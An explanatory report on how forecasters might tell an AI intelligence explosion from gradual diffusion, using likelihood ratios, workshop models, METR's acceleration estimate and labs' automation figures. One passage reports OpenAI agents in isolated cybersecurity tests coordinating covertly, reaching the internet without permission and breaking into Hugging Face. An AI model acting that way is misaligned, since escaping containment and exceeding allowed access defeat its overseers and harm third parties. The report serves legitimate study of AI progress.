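# Observable signs that would distinguish an AI intelligence explosion from gradual diffusion

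## What are the two trajectories, and where do their predictions differ?

Forecasters disagree about which of two trajectories artificial intelligence (AI) will follow. In an *explosion-driven trajectory*, AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up so sharply that years of advances take months or less. This hypothesised period is called an intelligence explosion. In a *diffusion-driven trajectory*, AI's effects spread only as fast as people learn to use it and organisations and institutions outside the laboratories adapt. This gradual diffusion is the more familiar course of technological change. A *sign*, or signpost, is an observation that someone names in advance as evidence about which trajectory is under way.

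A government that expects the wrong trajectory could cause harm either way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, so preparations must be in place before it starts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to behave like earlier technologies.

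### The explosion account

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that is far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

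Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop, but not at any particular speed. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or it might take years before a factory can produce a better design. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) addresses these delays by separating three loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or, with robots, builds more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The software loop therefore has the shortest delay, and it is also the most likely to be automated first because the work is entirely virtual.

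Most of the recent argument is about this software loop. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count nearly everything except hardware as software: training algorithms, model architecture, data, and "scaffolding", the extra programs that let a model use tools. They imagine AI systems that could replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company, and they hold the number of chips fixed to see whether software alone could sustain an explosion.

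Their argument has two steps. At the moment of full automation, the research workforce jumps. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by taking the roughly $10^{13}$ tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day and dividing by the $5 \times 10^5$ tokens that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours:

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that amounts to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

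A jump makes research faster once. Research keeps getting faster only if each software advance enlarges the effective workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. The *returns to research effort*, written *r*, measure this balance. In the standard model, fully automated research speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when *r* is below 1. Nobody has settled whether *r* is above 1 in practice, or whether scarce computing power and long training runs would interrupt this feedback loop.

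*AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and it can be partial. *Recursive self-improvement* is the closed loop in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. A company that has automated much of its AI research has not closed this loop if people still choose the experiments.

The best-known scenario of AI speeding up its own development is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates most of its research by mid-2027. The scenario's numbers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to compare software progress with and without AI's help. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without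 it.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's job, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's job, faster and cheaply | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

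The first row shows that even people who expect an explosion think bottlenecks matter a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100 times, but they expect it to speed up research as a whole only five times, because experiments still take time and people still have to choose which ones are worth running.

The precise dates deserve little weight. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, and they say the forecast relies heavily on intuition. *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The team's replacement model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, partly because the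 team now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later updates have moved the dates earlier again, but the mechanism has stayed the same throughout.

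### The diffusion account

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to have transformative effects over decades. They expect this pace because a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it changes much, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides based on their essay, Narayanan pairs each stage with the kind of evidence that tracks it.

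| Stage | What happens | Usual evidence | An example of a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around the same ideas |
| Application ("innovation") | Firms turn methods into products, such as AI code editors | Studies of how much users' work improves | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
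| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and norms adapt to it | Economic indicators | Reorganisation often needs many parties to agree |

Faster invention does not shorten the later, slower stages, so those stages determine how quickly the effects appear. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious to everyone. They also warn against treating deployment as diffusion, because a company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight and most of them may hardly use it.

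Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This position is reasonable, but it makes their account hard to test with news from AI labs.

The diffusion account bears on progress inside the laboratories in one way, through Narayanan's argument that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If that holds for most skills, slow adoption limits the experience available to the laboratories and so slows the software loop. Chan and colleagues partly agree, since they expect fields such as biology to depend on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. But they think AI research is different because an AI agent can change some code, run a test and see the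 result quickly, all inside a data centre. Much of the disagreement is about how far skills learned from fast digital feedback carry over to everything else.

National-security analysts apply a related idea to power between states. Its best-known statement is the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which the newsletter essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies as a model for Narayanan and Kapoor. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology strengthens the state that spreads it most widely through its economy, whether or not that state invented it. The natural measure for a government is *fielding time*, the time between a capability becoming available and a government body using it in routine operations. If Ding is right, a country with the best laboratories but slow ministries can lose ground to one with good-enough models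 and faster ministries. But Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, above all in cyberspace, before wide adoption has had time to matter.

### Why the accounts are not opposites

Eth and Davidson ask how fast AI improves inside a few companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how fast it changes life outside them. Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other.

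| | Slow uptake outside | Fast uptake outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast, accelerating progress inside laboratories** | Hidden explosion: AI improves itself while most firms and agencies carry on much as before | Open explosion: new systems spread almost as soon as they exist, as in *AI 2027* |
| **Steady progress inside laboratories** | Ordinary diffusion: effects build over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect | Rapid diffusion: large economic effects from models that improve at the familiar pace |

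The hidden explosion is hard to detect because it depends on *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. A laboratory could use its newest system to develop the next one for months while customers used something older. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen this way without anyone outside being able to see it. Business surveys and productivity statistics would still match what a diffusion theorist expects, since they measure the use of products already on sale. Someone who relied on them alone would place the world in the bottom-left cell.

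AI can also affect the world outside a laboratory without any customer adopting it. In mid-2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. The Hugging Face case fits that claim only if "deployed" includes use inside the company, and in that case the slow stages of adoption offer no protection.

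Narayanan has since made the limits of the framework more explicit. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived. By July 2026 he was including this condition in the opening argument of a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He was not very worried about the prospect, and he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Even so, his concession means that evidence of approaching recursive self-improvement would count against relying on the framework in a way that an impressive new product would not.

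### Measuring the two axes

Placing the world in one of the four cells requires measuring both axes. The outside axis can be measured with revenue figures, adoption surveys, economic statistics and fielding times. The inside axis needs more care because several quantities with similar names can change independently.

*Uplift* is how much more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. *Acceleration* is the present rate of capability improvement divided by an earlier rate. Engineers who write twice as much code with AI have a coding uplift of 2, but acceleration stays at 1 if slow experiments have always limited the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier is a third measure, which compares software progress with and without AI at the same moment rather than across years.

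Measuring acceleration requires a scale of capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Another measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The evaluation group METR popularised this measure, and Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the recent trend in time horizons to AI systems that can handle projects of several months by mid-2028.

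### What each side expects in the next one to three years

In late 2025, authors from both camps wrote down what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of their disagreement is about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. The table combines their statement with each camp's other writing.

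| Question | Explosion account | Diffusion account | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks | AI could match or beat human experts on nearly all of them by 2027 or 2028 | The same, though high scores are weak evidence about real jobs | Yes |
| Simple errands, such as booking a flight | AI may still fail at times in late 2029 | The same, and probably for much longer | Yes |
| Partly automated AI research | Progress quickens, but not dramatically, as other steps become the bottleneck | The same | Yes |
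| Uptake before strong AGI | Gradual | Gradual | Yes |
| Fully automated AI research | Possible within a few years, followed by sharp acceleration | Hard research problems stand in the way, and limits outside the laboratory would remain | No |
| Forecasting elections, or persuading people to act against their own interests | No reason to think that people are near the ceiling | AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people | No |
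| Jobs and the economy | Much as today until strong AGI, then rapid transformation | Change over decades | Only until strong AGI |

When both sides signed the joint statement, they thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo's median was 2030. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, so that agreement is now weaker.

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where three of its six authors looked for strong near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none. This makes it hard to identify early signs that would distinguish the two trajectories. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and a ratio near 1 means that the observation does little to distinguish them. Another saturated benchmark, or another year of gradual uptake, has a ratio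 near 1 because both camps predicted it. The ratios move away from 1 around full automation of AI research, and the first evidence of that will probably be internal to a company.

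## When does an observation favour one trajectory over the other?

An observation favours an explosion only if its likelihood ratio is above 1. Bayes' rule shows how far the observation should then move someone's estimate. The odds of an explosion are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and a new observation multiplies them:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{explosion})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{diffusion})}$$

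Suppose someone gives the explosion-driven trajectory a 25% probability and, for simplicity, treats diffusion as the only alternative, so the odds of an explosion are 1 to 3. The table uses invented probabilities to show how two signs would change this estimate.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under explosion | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability under diffusion | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 10 |
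| Probability of explosion if the sign appears | 31% | 77% |
| Probability of explosion if it does not appear | 14% | 19% |

The common sign could be another year of record benchmark scores, and the rare one a laboratory whose progress keeps accelerating after people stop directing its research. Even if an explosion is coming, the rare sign has only a 30% chance of appearing in the period under study. It is still strong evidence, because it would be very unlikely under diffusion.

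The absence of a strong sign like this is not very reassuring, because the sign is unlikely to appear on either trajectory. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 25% probability should expect to see the sign only about 10% of the time ($0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.03 \approx 0.1$). If it doesn't appear, their estimate falls only to 19%.

Forecasters usually find it hardest to estimate how likely an observation would be under the view they don't hold. A forecaster who expects an explosion can easily point out that a new result fits that view, but to get a likelihood ratio, someone also has to estimate how likely the result would be under gradual diffusion.

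### Signs that arrive together

Multiplying the ratios of several weak signs is valid only if the signs are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that seeing one does not change the chance of seeing the others. Ten such signs with a ratio of 1.33 each would have a combined ratio of about 18, which would raise the probability of an explosion from 25% to 86%.

Signs of AI progress are rarely independent. One better model can raise a coding score, lengthen the time horizon and raise the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in the same week. If ten signs always appear together, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the right answer is 31%.

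The correct ratio for a second sign takes the first as given:

$$\frac{P(\text{second sign} \mid \text{first sign, explosion})}{P(\text{second sign} \mid \text{first sign, diffusion})}$$

Once the ECI has jumped, a longer time horizon is likely under either trajectory, so this ratio is close to 1. Signs can also be dependent because they come from the same source. For example, three figures based on one company's staff survey share any errors in that survey.

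### Leading and trailing signs

A *leading* sign appears before the event it warns of, and a *trailing* sign appears during or after it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, discussed both kinds with researchers, forecasters and officials at a closed workshop in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), classes benchmarks as leading, because an AI system must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it. What companies do with AI is a trailing sign, but it reflects real use. Hiring, for instance, could trail far behind, since a company might sideline its researchers well before it changed whom it recruits.

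Earlier signs tend to be weaker evidence. Benchmark scores arrive early but barely help distinguish an intelligence explosion from gradual diffusion. Evidence that AI can set the direction of a research programme would be stronger, but Toner and colleagues warn that little of it may appear until shortly before full automation.

### Four models that share their early data

Participants at the workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four.

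In the explosive version of the *productivity-multiplier model*, AI first makes research perhaps 20% more productive. As AI takes over more of the work, research becomes 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as productive, and faster progress quickly removes any remaining obstacles. The same model can instead end in a *fizzle*. AI still automates more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive further rounds of improvement, and capabilities level off.

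The third model uses *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science about how much a system gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This simple form assumes that tasks follow one another. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the whole process runs 1.8 times faster. If the other half is never automated, the overall speedup can't exceed a factor of two, however fast the AI becomes. Toner and colleagues suggest that devising new research programmes and operating data centres might be among the parts that are hard to automate.

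In the *expanding pie* model, the list of tasks keeps growing. Each time AI takes over one kind of work, researchers find that further progress needs a new human contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very rapid, but people stay central to it.

| Model | Early data | Later data that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, explosion | AI does more of the research, and research speeds up | People do almost none of the work, and progress keeps accelerating |
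| Multiplier, fizzle | The same | People do almost none of the work, but progress levels off |
| Amdahl's law | The same | AI's share stops short of full automation, and the speed-up flattens |
| Expanding pie | The same | People keep moving into new kinds of research work |

A laboratory where AI does half the work and research runs 1.8 times faster could be in any of these rows. The later sign to look for depends on which models are being compared. AI's share of the work could eventually distinguish an explosion from Amdahl's law. Research becomes highly automated in both an explosion and a fizzle, so only the pace of progress after automation can distinguish those two.

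Workshop participants also disagreed about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to two questions: how little data a system needs to learn a new task (*sample efficiency*), and how far a field depends on *serial experimentation*, in which researchers need the result of one trial before they can design the next. If automated AI researchers learn other fields slowly, large effects outside the companies would lag behind automation inside them, which would give governments time to respond. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated. This would be a more useful sign than another coding score, because the camps expect different results.

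### How each camp explains away contrary data

Toner and colleagues found at the workshop that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, because both camps rely on assumptions that let them treat contrary evidence as temporary.

The slow camp sees AI's trouble with operating a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast camp blames poor software tools and predicts that performance will catch up once the tools improve. The roles reverse when AI automates a growing share of research tasks. The fast camp expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow camp replies that the tasks automated so far were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

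Either reply could be correct, but a camp that says its hypothesis predicted an unfavourable observation must then treat the opposite observation as weaker support. This is because the probabilities of an observation and of its absence must add up to 1 under any hypothesis. If persistent trouble with computers is just what one would expect before an explosion, the end of that trouble cannot also be strong evidence for an explosion.

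A chart that Anthropic published in 2026 tracks the share of the company's research tasks at different levels of automation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, extends the chart's lines to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. In September, Narayanan had drawn almost the opposite lesson from it. He noted that many software companies already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, because people will keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks and is hard to formalise.

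In his reply, Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of individual tasks would cause no sudden break in most cognitive jobs. His prediction is therefore compatible with a line on Anthropic's chart rising to 100%. If a laboratory's progress kept accelerating with nobody doing the work between tasks, that would be strong evidence against his view.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

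Data is harder to explain away when people have written down their predictions beforehand. *AI 2027* contained many such predictions, and *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a self-assessment of those for 2025. It measures how fast reality moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means exactly on pace.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
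| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Averaged by category, the quantitative measures moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The team preferred this method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central fast trajectory from the team's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

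These grades compare reality with only one account. A pace of 65% would be evidence against an explosion if diffusion theorists had predicted a slower one, but they had no comparable list of numbers, and they also expected benchmarks to rise. Even the large misses are ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey that tracks something close to the *AI 2027* worldview. Its respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The technology was slightly weaker than they expected and demand was much stronger, which fits neither account especially well.

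A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift in AI software research, the measure closest to the disputed mechanism, was far behind, scoring only 17%. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the score was low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the initial uplift, and much less because growth had been slow. The team had made its original estimate before METR published a controlled trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, the team estimated that uplift was about at the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. This was real evidence against the scenario's dates, but not much evidence about what would happen once AI could do most of the research.

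Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, so he came to consider such fast progress less likely. An explicit threshold makes this kind of update possible, but missing it rules out an early explosion much more clearly than a later one.

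At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected slower growth in computing power and staff, so it moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It said data from 2026 would probably not show whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

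One way to find informative signs is to ask people in advance how they would respond to a result. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, did this with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions.

The main question was about *effective compute*, which combines gains from larger computers and better algorithms by measuring how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had achieved various results.

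| Assumed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some remained much more sceptical |

Dividing the odds after an assumed result by the odds before it turns these answers into likelihood ratios. For the superforecasters, success at month-long projects has a ratio of about 2.5. For the experts, it is about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. The experts' view that AI can replace researchers has a ratio of at least 4 for the experts themselves. These ratios are rough because they come from group medians, but their ranking of the signs is plausible, and the strongest sign is also the latest to appear.

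Success at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, would have changed few minds in either group, because many participants already expected AI to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027.

METR concluded that month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups about acceleration. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed people at a month of open-ended research, the gap between their forecasts shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But both still put the chance of a threefold acceleration at only about one in five, so their closer agreement is not evidence for an explosion.

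The groups still disagreed widely about what would happen outside the laboratories. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability above 18%. The superforecasters gave each one less than 0.5%, and the gap remained even when a tenfold acceleration was assumed. The experts generally took rapid acceleration to imply human-level general AI. Many superforecasters doubted this, or thought that physical limits and human intervention would hold back its effects. The percentages are only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and some may have misread the definitions. At the CSET workshop, too, people could agree about research automation and still disagree about what would follow.

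### What both camps have agreed would count

In the "common ground" essay that Asterisk published in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, because they expect AI to need long experience of the real world first.

This test is clear, but it would come very late. *AI 2027* says AI stops being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, when it can match top people at many or most jobs. A government that waited for both camps to agree would probably miss its chance to prepare.

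A more useful disagreement in the essay is about the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work. *AI 2027* treats the gap as small enough for some research benchmarks to be important evidence about automation, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could beat every expert on such a test and still be unable to do the job. Measuring AI on real research projects could therefore distinguish between these views sooner than harder tests would. The essay also mentions joint work on measures that would distinguish the two futures in advance.

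### The evidence that moved forecasts in November 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project saw little reason to change its forecast dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and better methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wanted alternatives to the time-horizon trend, partly because forecasters disagree so much about whether it will steepen that they can make vastly different predictions from the same data.

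Less than three months later, all the November update's authors thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

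A result that unlikely was a good reason to revise the team's model. Whether it favours explosion over diffusion depends on the probability a diffusion theorist would have given it, which nobody recorded. If that was 1%, against 4% under the explosion account, the likelihood ratio is 4, and someone who gave the explosion account a 25% probability should raise it to 57%. If it was also 4%, the result should not change their view. In the common-ground essay, both camps expected partial automation to speed up research, though not dramatically. People can reasonably disagree about whether a speed-up of 1.7 is dramatic. Amdahl's law allows partial automation to produce it, since the formula above gives 1.7 if very fast AI takes over about 41% of the work.

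The team's methods mostly estimate when an explosion would arrive, and they assume the route to it. The table gives the team's estimated dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |
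| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's chart |
| Extend the uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 | Recent speed-up; staff self-reports for the later date |
| Keep only the runs of the team's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

The agreement between these dates looks stronger than it is, because the methods share inputs and much of the information comes from one company. The final method is also limited because it includes no diffusion model for comparison. It selects, from many simulated futures, the ones that match METR's estimate, but all those futures come from a model in which automated research leads to superintelligence.

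Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, and dispute only the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at nearly everything. METR's estimate has no bearing on that step, so it should not change their view of it. He also suspects that Anthropic had given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds the estimate much more alarming. She calculates that AI may already be making researchers about ten times faster, since their labour is only one input to progress, and warns that the effect could compound rapidly.

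According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also reported seeing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The value of this finding depends on which of the four workshop models is right. It counts against a bottleneck that should already be visible, but Toner and colleagues pointed out that a bottleneck that has not yet taken effect looks the same as one that does not exist.

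Some readers thought the report should have changed few minds because its findings were predictable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the companies had been describing this pace for months and asks what people had expected METR to find. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. His complaint fits the test, because the report added little for readers who already believed the companies. Confirmation by an outside group was new information for anyone who had doubted them, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

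A fair update also has to include evidence against an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the *AI 2027* scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The scenario's figures are more than 100 times too high. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with those of its rivals in 2026, which should have been less likely if better internal models were already giving the leaders a decisive advantage.

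METR's estimate is moderate evidence that AI research automation is speeding up progress inside at least one laboratory, but weak evidence about whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion. The ratio would be less of a guess if Narayanan and Kapoor had published their probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up in August, alongside Kokotajlo's 4%.

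## What does the share of laboratory research done by AI show?

AI companies now publish figures for how much of their own research AI does. Most of the recent figures come from Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and two September 2026 reports, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. They are the most direct public evidence of how far the automation of AI research has gone, but they measure different quantities that people often confuse.

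| Quantity | What it counts | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written | Lines of code that AI wrote | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Share of tasks delegated | Work that people hand to AI, even if they have to correct it | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI, August 2026 | How much help the AI needed |
| Share of work finished without close supervision | Work that AI mostly completes from a high-level request | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Whether this work was holding research back |
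| Share of research contributions | Advances that AI produced | No agreed measure | – |

A laboratory where AI writes all the code and people have all the ideas would have 100% in the first row and close to 0% in the last.

### Code written by AI

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits in January 2025. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself, whereas earlier chatbots could only suggest snippets for an engineer to paste.

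Anthropic's 80% figure counts only lines of code that go into production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably somewhat low even for production code, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because ordinary software, not people, generated part of the rest. The share is now so close to its maximum that it could look much the same in a year whether or not research had accelerated sharply.

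The amount of code can still grow. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though elsewhere the essay uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline year in that period gives a similar result, but output was already climbing in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Opinions among its staff vary, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

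### Hours and tasks handed to agents

OpenAI measures how much work it delegates to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to work through tasks of many steps, by how long they run. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, up from less than 1 before June.

At 3.1 to 1, agents supply about 76% of the combined hours, but their share of the research may differ, because an agent may spend six hours on a dead end or finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

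The company also sorted the agents' output by research task, using a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments as they ran. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

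That last result is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured the shares in tokens. Writing a training program takes many thousands of tokens, while a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. Other evidence supports the result, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, mostly by customers. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

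Agents also need help along the way. Over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed less than half of the successful tasks without help, and an even smaller share of all such tasks, since some failed. If 70% of the tasks succeeded, for example, agents completed under 35% of the total without help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded unclear cases.

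OpenAI nevertheless says it has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Both can be true because the company defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

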